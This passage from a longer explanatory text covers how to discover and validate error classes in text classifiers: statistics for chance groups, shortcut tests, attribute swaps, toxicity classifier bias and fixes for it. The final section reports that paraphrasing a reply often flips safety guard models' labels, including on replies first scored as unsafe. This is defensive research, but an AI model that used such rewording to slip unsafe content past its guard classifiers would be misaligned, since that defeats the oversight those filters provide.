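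Retesting can find damage that nobody thought to prevent. The software team that was picking tasks out of meeting notes used AdaTest to teach its model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task. The model then also mistook "the event will be attended by the dean" for a task, until the next round corrected it. After about three hours of these rounds, the model's F1 scores on two new sets of texts were 77.3 and 76.5. The team's earlier corrections, made with the same language model but without retesting, had reached 65.6 and 66.0.

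A bad first round isn't always a reason to give up. Atreja and colleagues' system tried to improve a model that already answered 91.7% of a set of science questions correctly. Its first attempt reduced this to 87.8%, so a maintainer who released that correction without testing it would have made the model worse. Later attempts raised the score to 93.3%.

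## Whether a discovered error class is real

In the invented batch of ten errors, the first description to pass its check was too broad, but the failures it was based on were real. A search through many groups can also find one whose high failure rate is only due to chance.

### How chance produces error classes

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of texts wrong and its errors fall completely at random, so it has no error classes. A program divides 4,000 texts into 200 groups of 20. Each group contains one error on average, and the probability that a particular group contains four or more is

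1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ = 1.6%,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 3. Among 200 groups, about three will therefore have an error rate of 20% or higher, at least four times the average. The probability of finding at least one such group is 1 − 0.984²⁰⁰, or 96%. A language model could probably describe what its 20 texts have in common, since most sets of 20 texts have something in common.

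Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a group must have so many errors that chance would produce that many or more at most 0.025% of the time, which here means at least seven errors in 20. This is so strict that a real class on which the classifier fails 20% of the time would reach seven errors only about 9% of the time.

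Testing the suspicious groups again on new texts is usually better. If the maintainer collects 20 new texts for each group, there is a 95% probability that none of the three chance groups reaches four errors again. The real class would reach four errors 59% of the time, and more often with more texts.

Some search tools have such safeguards built in. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes one that starts with an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up part of the allowance and each discovery adds to it, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance how many groups to test. *SubROC* (2025) describes a tool that searches one part of the data and tests the groups it finds on another part. It compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and mix of labels, and corrects for the number of groups tested.

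*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses decoys to estimate how many discoveries chance would produce. Its method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without it. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes/no labels among the examples, which breaks any real link with the errors.

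Suppose there are ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and six decoys show a difference of at least 25 percentage points. Since 3% of the decoys reached that difference by chance, about 0.3 of the ten properties should too. That is 5% of the six properties that reached it, which is below the method's limit of 10%, so all six go on to a second test with separate examples. To pass, a property must show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction as before.

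Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions they had written for Claude Haiku 4.5, designing some to require a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. They then tested samples from two public benchmarks. An existing search program, SliceLine, found groups with high error rates in both, but neither JANUS nor standard statistical tests confirmed any of the 48 properties tested.

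The benchmarks may still have contained error classes, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of that size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the larger sample and 46 for the smaller before JANUS found it 80% of the time. An audit this small can reliably find only very large classes of error, so a maintainer learns little from finding none. JANUS also confirmed patterns in up to 8.5% of simulated audits where the data had none.

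### Whether descriptions hold up

A model can fail on a group of inputs for a genuine reason, and people can still describe the group wrongly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this with 15 people and a model that detects objects in photographs. The participants looked at 40 groups of photographs, up to 20 at a time, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

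The researchers then checked 180 of these guesses. For each one, they collected up to 40 photographs that matched the description and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same object. People guessed correctly more often with groups from Domino and PlaneSpot than with random errors, so the methods helped somewhat.

The number of photographs in a group that matched a person's description did not predict whether the description was correct. For example, if 18 of 20 misclassified stop signs are in snow, "stop signs in snow" describes the group well, but the model may still recognise nearly all other snowy stop signs. Those aren't in the group because the search was looking for errors. People also often described the same group differently, which a maintainer who asked only one person wouldn't notice.

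Gao and colleagues, who developed AdaVision, likewise found that the model failed on automatically proposed groups at close to its ordinary rate.

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) planted error classes with known members in tests on text classifiers. It mixed misclassified texts that shared a feature, such as negation, with randomly chosen texts, and counted how many of the planted texts each method put into its error groups. On average across nine data sets, Domino found 54% of the planted texts and the paper's own method, Edisa, found 59%. But only about 19% of the texts in those groups were planted, so someone reading a group could easily miss what the planted texts had in common.

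The results also varied greatly between data sets. When the planted feature was a mention of men or women in online comments, both methods caught at least 95% of the texts. On short film reviews labelled positive or negative, Edisa caught 12% and Domino 11%. Domino was not designed around text and seems to transfer poorly to this kind of sentiment data.

Hua and colleagues also tested whether the groups could predict errors on new texts. The table shows the share of flagged texts that the classifier misclassified, averaged over the nine data sets.

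| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Lowest confidence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

Both methods did much better than random choice, so the groups contained real information about where these classifiers fail. But Domino did no better than picking the texts the classifier was least confident about.

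Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked whether error classes worth knowing about exist in the first place. They used two measures for a group G:

coverage = errors in G / all errors
error ratio = errors in G / correct answers in G

The hypothetical 200 self-descriptions include 140 of the classifier's 500 errors, so their coverage is 28%. The other 60 were classified correctly, which gives an error ratio of 140 to 60, or 2.3. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum ratio at 0.5, or one error in every three answers.

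They applied this to 4,900 school mathematics problems already labeled with the skill each one required. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five skills above the minimum, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Error classes did exist, and the skill labels made it unnecessary to mine for them.

The researchers then hid the labels and tested whether automatic methods could recover the known classes. A language model scored how well each method's descriptions matched those classes, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. It averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. IntegrAI, which groups errors by their representations, never scored above 3.25. According to Stringham and colleagues, descriptions that score 3 often leave out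 something important.

Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work. They measure whether a known class appears somewhere among a method's descriptions, with no penalty for false descriptions. A maintainer who didn't already know which classes were real would have to test every description.

Descriptions can still be useful to people. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to predict when a language model would fail, before and after reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them improved. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no comparison group. On questions about moral scenarios, participants' accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't really fit. A true description can therefore mislead readers who can't tell which cases it covers.

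### Editing out the suspected cause

Even when a model reliably fails on new texts from a group, the cause may not be the feature that the group's description names. For example, sentences about illness may also be short, and the model could be failing because of their length. The most direct check is to remove the suspected feature without changing the correct label and see whether the prediction changes.

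Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for shortcuts. They tested it mainly on natural language inference, where one of the possible labels is that the second sentence contradicts the first. Their system works in six steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
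2. The system repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates, which reduced 625 patterns to 172.
3. It tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label more often than chance would explain, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on separate data. It kept the ten best patterns.
4. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the associated label more often there.
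5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label has stayed the same.
6. The system compares the classifier's predictions before and after. It confirms a shortcut if the probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

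The system confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, though both were trained on the same data. In one of the three patterns confirmed only for BERT, the first sentence says that something exists and the second contains "no" or "none". This pattern was associated with contradiction in the training data, but RoBERTa hardly relied on it. Searching the data alone could not have revealed this difference between the models.

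The pattern most strongly linked to a label failed the test for both classifiers. If the first sentence contained "always", "all" or "every" and the second contained "never", "none" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher than otherwise. The probability still fell by about seven points, and with only 27 edited examples, the test was too small to show that the classifiers ignore this pattern.

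On film reviews, the system confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, and the average shift was below one point. The patterns were mostly lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent". These words are associated with positive reviews because they express praise, which a sentiment classifier is supposed to detect. Rewriting a review to remove "excellent" but keep the same opinion also leaves plenty of other praise for the classifier to use.

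The results depend on the quality of the edits, so a graduate-level reviewer checked 100 that the system had accepted. The correct label stayed the same in 94, and the edit removed the pattern in 98. Most of the mistakes were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". These numbers are good, but they come from one reviewer and a small sample.

A larger problem is that when an example contained several patterns, the system usually removed them together. For a classifier of toxic comments, removing religious words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 points, but some of those edits may also have removed insults, another pattern on the list. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on what the pattern contributes. In a stricter test, they removed one pattern at a time, and nine of the ten patterns in toxic comments still passed for BERT.

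The system also compares each text only with its own rewritten version, so some of the fall could come from the rewriting itself, particularly if the classifier was already very confident about the original. The tiny shifts on film reviews suggest that this effect is small there, but measuring it would require harmless edits to the same texts.

### A flip rate needs something to compare it with

The same problem affects attribute swaps. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 questions about 919 medical cases. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The 14.9% figure is therefore not strong evidence of gender bias on its own.

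A gender swap changes both the patient's gender and the wording, so either could cause the model's answer to flip. Yang and colleagues propose comparing each swap with a harmless edit of about the same size, because larger paraphrases cause more flips. For one question about whether a patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% when a paraphrase changed 5% of the words and word parts to 14% when it changed 60%.

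An earlier study of medical advice had reported effects of gender and writing style. When this comparison was applied to that study, only five of 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The tests covered four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. All five significant results came from the smaller model, on edits that added expressive language such as "really" and exclamations, and none involved gender.

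A test that rarely finds anything could be too weak, so Yang and colleagues ran two checks. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", which should change the answer, and the two models changed theirs 87% and 96% of the time. They also raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, which had almost no more effect than a paraphrase.

In a small example comparing the two rates, two hypothetical sentiment classifiers each label 200 reviews. One copy of each review has "Muslim" replaced with "Christian", and another has a harmless edit of the same size.

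| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips after the swap | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| Flips after the harmless edit | 26 (13%) | 10 (5%) |
| Reviews that flip only after the swap | 18 | 24 |
| Reviews that flip only after the harmless edit | 14 | 4 |

The flip rate after the swap is the same for both classifiers. A better test of whether the swap matters uses only the reviews that flip after one edit but not the other. If the swap were no more disruptive than the harmless edit, each of these reviews would be equally likely to have flipped after either one. For classifier A, 18 of the 32 flipped after the swap. Chance alone would produce at least that many 30% of the time, so the swap may have no special effect. For classifier B, 24 of the 28 flipped after the swap, and chance alone would produce at least that many less than once in 10,000 tries.

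Classifier A could still be biased. Suppose all 30 of its flips after the swap went from negative to positive, while the harmless edits caused equal numbers of flips in each direction. The two flip rates would be just as close, but the classifier would clearly be rating reviews more positively when they mention Christians.

Yang and colleagues found a bias that would have looked trivial if measured only by flip rate, which is how often the model's answer changes. They asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the model's score for "professor" relative to "nurse". This shift rarely changed the answer because it was small compared with the usual gap between the two scores. It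 could matter more in a task where the scores are closer.

Yang and colleagues' results on medical advice shouldn't be too reassuring either. The study used only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison stricter than intended. They say that a result indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing does not necessarily mean that gender has no effect.

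A comparison with neutral edits can also strengthen a finding. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested six models that sort reports of political violence into categories such as battles, riots and violence against civilians. They inserted loaded phrases into reports from Cameroon and Nigeria and also made neutral edits. Adding "using excessive force" changed 14.9% of labels for Cameroon and 19.3% for Nigeria, while neutral edits changed 12.2% for Cameroon and 4.4% for Nigeria. The phrase therefore had a clear effect only on the Nigerian reports.

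The most striking figure in that study is also the least reliable. Adding "violating human rights" flipped 66.7% of labels for Cameroon, but that was four of six cases, and the six were probably a single report run through all six models. The p-value was 0.005, which misses the threshold of about 0.003 set by a Bonferroni correction for the 16 phrases in the table. In Cameroon, replacing one armed group with another had no clear effect on any model, but that comparison was also weak because each model had only 15 neutral edits.

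### When a swap changes the claim

Adding "violating human rights" to a report arguably adds a fact, so a model that then predicts violence against civilians may be right. Swapping an attribute can also change what a sentence claims. "The baker discriminated against the straight couple" is a different and much less familiar claim than "the baker discriminated against the gay couple", and a classifier could reasonably treat the two differently.

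*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured how often this happens. Klein took online comments that mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and used a fixed rule to replace those words with "Christian" or "straight". Two language models judged whether each swap had changed only the group. Both accepted 13% of 762 swaps. For 400 comments in which "Muslim" replaced "Christian", both accepted 29%. They rejected most of the others because the swap changed a claim about the group.

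The judges were strict. Klein compared their verdicts on restaurant reviews with human labels and found that 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, but that they rejected half of the correct edits. In the online comments, both judges accepted only 43% of edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. The true share of valid swaps is therefore probably well above 13%, but it is still likely to be low, because the same judges accepted 62% of edits that changed a group's name to a closely related one, such as "Christian" to "Protestant".

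Whether judges accept an edit depends greatly on the kind of text. When a language model changed the names, pronouns and other gendered words in short biographies of surgeons and nurses, both judges accepted 93% of the edits. A biography usually stays just as plausible when its subject's gender changes, but people arguing online about a religion often make claims specific to it, which may not be plausible for another religion.

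One reply is that imperfect swaps are good enough to find cases for review. If a swap changes a classifier's label, a person can read both versions in a few seconds and decide whether the change was justified. A fixed rule can produce thousands of pairs with almost no effort, and a filter as strict as Klein's would discard many real failures along with the bad edits.

Klein's results give this reply some support. Klein studied probes, which are small programs that read a concept such as toxicity from a language model's internal values, and ranked them by how much the swaps changed their scores. The ranking was nearly the same whether it used all the edits or only the accepted ones. Finding which of several systems is most sensitive to a swap may therefore not require perfect edits. For the restaurant reviews, though, the size of the effect depended on which edits Klein counted.

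So unfiltered swaps are reasonable for listing suspicious cases or roughly comparing systems, but they are a poor basis for saying that a classifier treats Muslims unfairly in 15% of comments. In some of those comments, the swap may have changed the claim itself, so the classifier may have been right to change its label.

### When to call a class real

A maintainer can reasonably call an error class real if it meets five conditions:

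1. **The description is clear.** Two people who work separately should mostly agree on which texts fit it.
2. **The failures recur.** On new texts that fit the description, the classifier fails much more often than on similar texts that don't. The maintainer writes down the description and the expected labels before running the test.
3. **Chance is an unlikely explanation.** The maintainer counts every group the search considered, including those that looked uninteresting, or tests the chosen group on data that played no part in the search.
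4. **The suspected cause matters.** Editing it out changes the predictions more than harmless edits of the same size do, or changes them more consistently in one direction.
5. **A person has checked the examples.** Somebody has read a sample of the texts and edits and agrees with the labels.

The number of new texts needed depends on how much the error rates differ. If a classifier fails on 5% of ordinary texts and 20% of the suspected class, 100 new texts from that class are enough to test a single class chosen in advance. Ten or more errors would occur about 3% of the time if the class's true error rate were 5%, and more than 99% of the time if it were 20%.

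In the invented batch, the class about illness and disability comes close to qualifying as real, because the maintainer settled on the description before the final test and 17 errors in 20 are far too many to be chance. The cause is still uncertain. To test it, the maintainer could change "I am deaf in one ear" to "I am left-handed", which should also be neutral, and compare the effect with that of a harmless rewording such as "I'm deaf in one ear".

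A group that meets every condition except the fourth can still be useful. The maintainer could send texts in that group to a person for review, or warn users about them, without knowing why the classifier fails.

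## Whether deployed classifiers still fail under paraphrase and attribute swaps

Many of the failures described so far come from models that are several generations old, and newer models do much better. Stringham and colleagues found five weak skills in GPT-3.5 Turbo but only one in GPT-4o. In Yang and colleagues' medical cases, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer barely more often than paraphrasing a sentence did. Repeatedly replacing a model with a better one may correct many error classes without anyone describing them, and a team that spends months looking for error classes may be studying weaknesses the next model won't have.

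This is a serious argument against both patching and discovery, but it holds only if the better model is the one in use. A company that labels millions of comments a day has good reason to run a small, cheap model. A better average score can also hide a class of error that has hardly shrunk.

Toxicity classifiers are a good test case because in 2017 researchers described a class of error in these classifiers, traced it to the training data and published a correction. If commercial services still made the same errors years later, general progress is not enough to remove such classes of error.

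### How "gay" came to count as toxic

A toxicity classifier scores comments by how likely they are to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google sister company, built one from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score.

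The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the held-out data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the share was the same in training, then

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%.

So the rule "comments containing 'gay' are toxic" was right more often than not on the training data. It is the same kind of shortcut as "no" in the five film reviews.

Dixon and colleagues corrected it by adding harmless text to the data. They checked 51 identity terms and, for the most lopsided ones, added text until the toxic share of texts containing each term matched that of the whole data set. They matched the shares separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. On the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 extra examples, and they added 4,620 in all. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they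 assumed were harmless, so nobody had to label it. They checked 1,000 of the additions, and 99.5% were harmless.

They then tested the classifier on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". To measure how unevenly the false alarms fell, they added up the differences between the overall false-alarm rate and the rate for each term t:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

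This sum was 74.1 for the original classifier, 52.9 after balancing, and 77.7 for a control classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen additions, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. A single model tested on 51 terms could not score above 51, so the sums presumably cover all ten models the researchers trained of each kind. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11.

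The correction barely changed the classifier's performance on ordinary comments. Its AUC, the probability that it scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959. But more than two thirds of the unevenness remained, and the researchers had balanced only the terms they had thought to list.

The harm this does depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead read the high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, acceptable comments containing the word will appear sooner than others.

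Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write online. A follow-up paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), introduced a large test set of real comments.

### What a name does to a score

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took real comments containing a pronoun such as "she", 1,000 from each of four online sources, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. Their method needs no labels because it only compares the classifier's scores with each other.

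One toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the name in a comment changed, the highest and lowest scores differed by a little over 0.10 on average. For a sentiment classifier with a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.36 to 0.42.

A change in score matters most when it changes the label. If A is the set of comments the classifier calls toxic with the pronoun and B is the set it calls toxic with a name, Prabhakaran and colleagues calculate

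1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 comments toxic. After the replacement, it still labels 80 of them toxic, along with ten others, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 80/110, or 27%. The flip rate is only 3%, since 30 of the 1,000 labels changed. The Jaccard distance is higher because it leaves out the 890 comments labeled non-toxic both times. Prabhakaran and colleagues found distances between 10% and 40%, depending on the threshold for calling a comment toxic.

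They did not compare these changes with those caused by harmless edits, and names can carry real meaning. As they acknowledge, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. An average can also hide differences between comments, since names moved the scores of mild comments more than those of very toxic ones. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) deals with this by measuring each term's effect separately in 33 template sentences that cover a range of toxicity.

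Prabhakaran and colleagues also suggest a correction for people who can't retrain the model. The system could score several copies of a comment, each with a different name from a list, and average the scores. A customer of a commercial service could do this too, but each comment would require several queries. Averaging would reduce the effect of any name on the list, including names that had never caused a complaint.

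### A penalty for unequal scores

A developer who can retrain the model can build the same idea into its training. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started with a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They measure this kind of unfairness with what they call the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a comment x, it is the average difference in score between x and all the versions x′ that name a different group:

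gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

They compared three corrections. One replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier reads the comment. Another adds swapped copies of comments to the training data, with the original labels. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

Σ loss(x) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability, which for a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). λ sets the penalty's weight. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to g values of 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair of sentences adds 7.8λ to the total. The penalty is zero whenever the two scores agree, whatever the right label is. In effect, the penalty makes an invariance test part of the training.

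Garg and colleagues used 35 identity terms in training and held out others for testing. The gaps in the table are for short, harmless comments.

| Correction | Gap, trained terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
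| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The placeholder makes the gap zero by design, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now wrongly calls both sentences toxic. Logit pairing did much better here because it gave both sentences a low score.

Logit pairing removed nearly all of the gap on the trained terms but only about a sixth of it on the held-out terms. The developers wanted the classifier to ignore which group a comment mentions, but it had mostly learned to ignore the differences between 35 listed words. Luz de Araujo and Roth's reading model showed a similar pattern.

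Equal scores are also sometimes wrong. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a classifier that scores the two alike will miss some abuse. The overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but among toxic comments with identity terms, logit pairing missed 83 that the original classifier had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic partly because of the group they named. The researchers tried to protect such cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the scores on toxic comments still became nearly equal across identity terms, apparently because the model had learned to represent those terms almost identically.

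### Five commercial services in 2024

By 2019, developers had a diagnosis of the problem, several tests for it and at least two partial corrections. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether the problem remained in five services that websites use to moderate comments: OpenAI's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results describe the services as they were then.

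One experiment swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups and compared the scores. It used 34 pairs of terms, none of them insults, in about 25,700 pairs of sentences based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,200 based on real posts.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate-speech score in every service and on both kinds of sentence. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white" did. Amazon's service had the strongest bias against terms for Muslims and Jews, though this bias disappeared in sentences that were already hateful. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

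Hartmann and colleagues did not include harmless edits for comparison, but such edits would be unlikely to produce an average shift of 0.24 in one direction.

Another experiment tested the services on collections of labelled texts. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements, many of which are hateful but contain no slurs. HateXplain contains short, often explicit posts by real people.

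| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

One of these figures looks doubtful. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report for OpenAI would imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones, not 33.2%.

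Google's service did particularly badly on statements about some groups. ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people included 200 hateful ones, but the service flagged 385, including at least 185 that were harmless.

To find what the errors had in common, the researchers masked words and queried the services again, which let them estimate how much each word had contributed to the score. Two of them then sorted about 2,000 errors by hand. Their agreement was well above chance but far from complete, so the share of errors in each category is approximate.

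- Among harmless texts that a service flagged, many merely mentioned a group or described something that had happened to it. Others argued against hate speech, or used slurs that members of a group have reclaimed.
- Among hateful texts that a service missed, 19% to 28% expressed the hate indirectly. Another 8% to 15% referred to the group by an unusual name that the service apparently did not recognise.

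Both kinds of error could come from the same shortcut. A service that relies on the names of groups will flag harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that don't. A maintainer who counted only false alarms would overlook the missed hateful texts, and could cause the service to miss more of them by lowering all the scores.

Perspective is developed by Jigsaw, where Dixon and colleagues worked. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of its false alarms in the sample, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. This would fit with years of work on that error class having reduced it, although an outside audit cannot establish the cause. But Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen.

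Part of that failure came from the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.829, so it usually scored hateful texts above harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts still fell below the threshold. A website could catch many more by lowering it. Hartmann and colleagues complain that most of the companies give customers little guidance on how to adjust the threshold.

The texts were harder than ordinary comments, and half of those in each collection were hateful, so these percentages don't estimate error rates on a real website. They do show that all five services still made a class of error described seven years earlier, in 2017.

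### Rewording a reply

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, label a language model's reply safe or unsafe before the user sees it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six downloadable classifiers: a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. One classifier gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another polite refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41.

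For a larger test, Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5, to rephrase replies without changing their meaning or tone. They then used the same model to check whether each new version meant the same as the original, and discarded those that failed. A label flipped if the safety score crossed 0.5. They divided the original replies into three groups by how confident the score was, because a flip from a confident score is more worrying than one from a borderline score.

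| Score of the original reply | Replies with at least one flip, across the six classifiers |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | 36% to 75% |

The first row is good evidence for the view that the problem is small. When a classifier labels a reply safe with high confidence, ordinary rewording almost never changes the label. Most replies in everyday use are harmless, so users would seldom notice sensitivity to paraphrase.

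The last row is the one that matters for safety, because a safety classifier exists to catch unsafe replies. Its figures look worse than they are because they count a reply if any of its paraphrases flips, whereas a flip rate counts individual paraphrases. If a reply has ten paraphrases and each has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The figures also seem to come from few replies, since one is 35.71%, which is 5 out of 14.

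Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning as well. When Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen on sentence pairs that people had rated, 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92% but rejected more than nine tenths of the good pairs. In one example, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so a lower score is arguably right.

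### Training on agreement within a set

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrases to retrain the classifiers. Nobody has to label anything. For each set of n paraphrases with scores pᵢ, the method chooses one target score p̂ and trains the classifier to reduce

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The choice of target turned out to matter a great deal. Suppose five versions of a reply score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.50, which is right on the border between safe and unsafe. But three of the five scores are low, and the mean is in the middle only because two are very high. Pinneri and Louizos therefore look at the shape of the scores, after the same logarithmic conversion that Garg and colleagues use:

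1. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.25.
2. If a few are much lower, the target is the 75th percentile.
3. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the middle, for example the 40th percentile.

With a target of 0.25, the average distance in the example is 0.27. Nearly all of it comes from the two high scores, so training mainly lowers those.

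Training towards the mean gave even fewer flips in some groups, but accuracy fell. The training pushed scores upwards until the classifiers called nearly everything safe, and a classifier that gives nearly every input the same label rarely flips.

The next table shows the results for the shape-based target. The first column averages the flip figures for the three groups of replies, weighting each group equally. Accuracy and calibration error come from BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labelled replies. Calibration error is the average difference between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right.

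| Classifier | Replies with a flip | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, larger | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard, smaller | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian, larger | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian, smaller | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma, larger | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
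| ShieldGemma, smaller | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

Flips fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose slightly in five of the six classifiers. This is a much better tradeoff than most of the narrow corrections described earlier, which often reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. Calibration improved in four classifiers and got worse in both versions of Granite Guardian. The largest improvement in the detailed results is about 35%, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 40%.

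This method can use paraphrases of any reply, and it penalizes the classifier wherever their scores disagree, including in cases nobody has noticed. It therefore corrects the general tendency to react to wording. To patch paraphrase sensitivity, by contrast, a maintainer has to find a reply whose label flips and add that reply to the training data.

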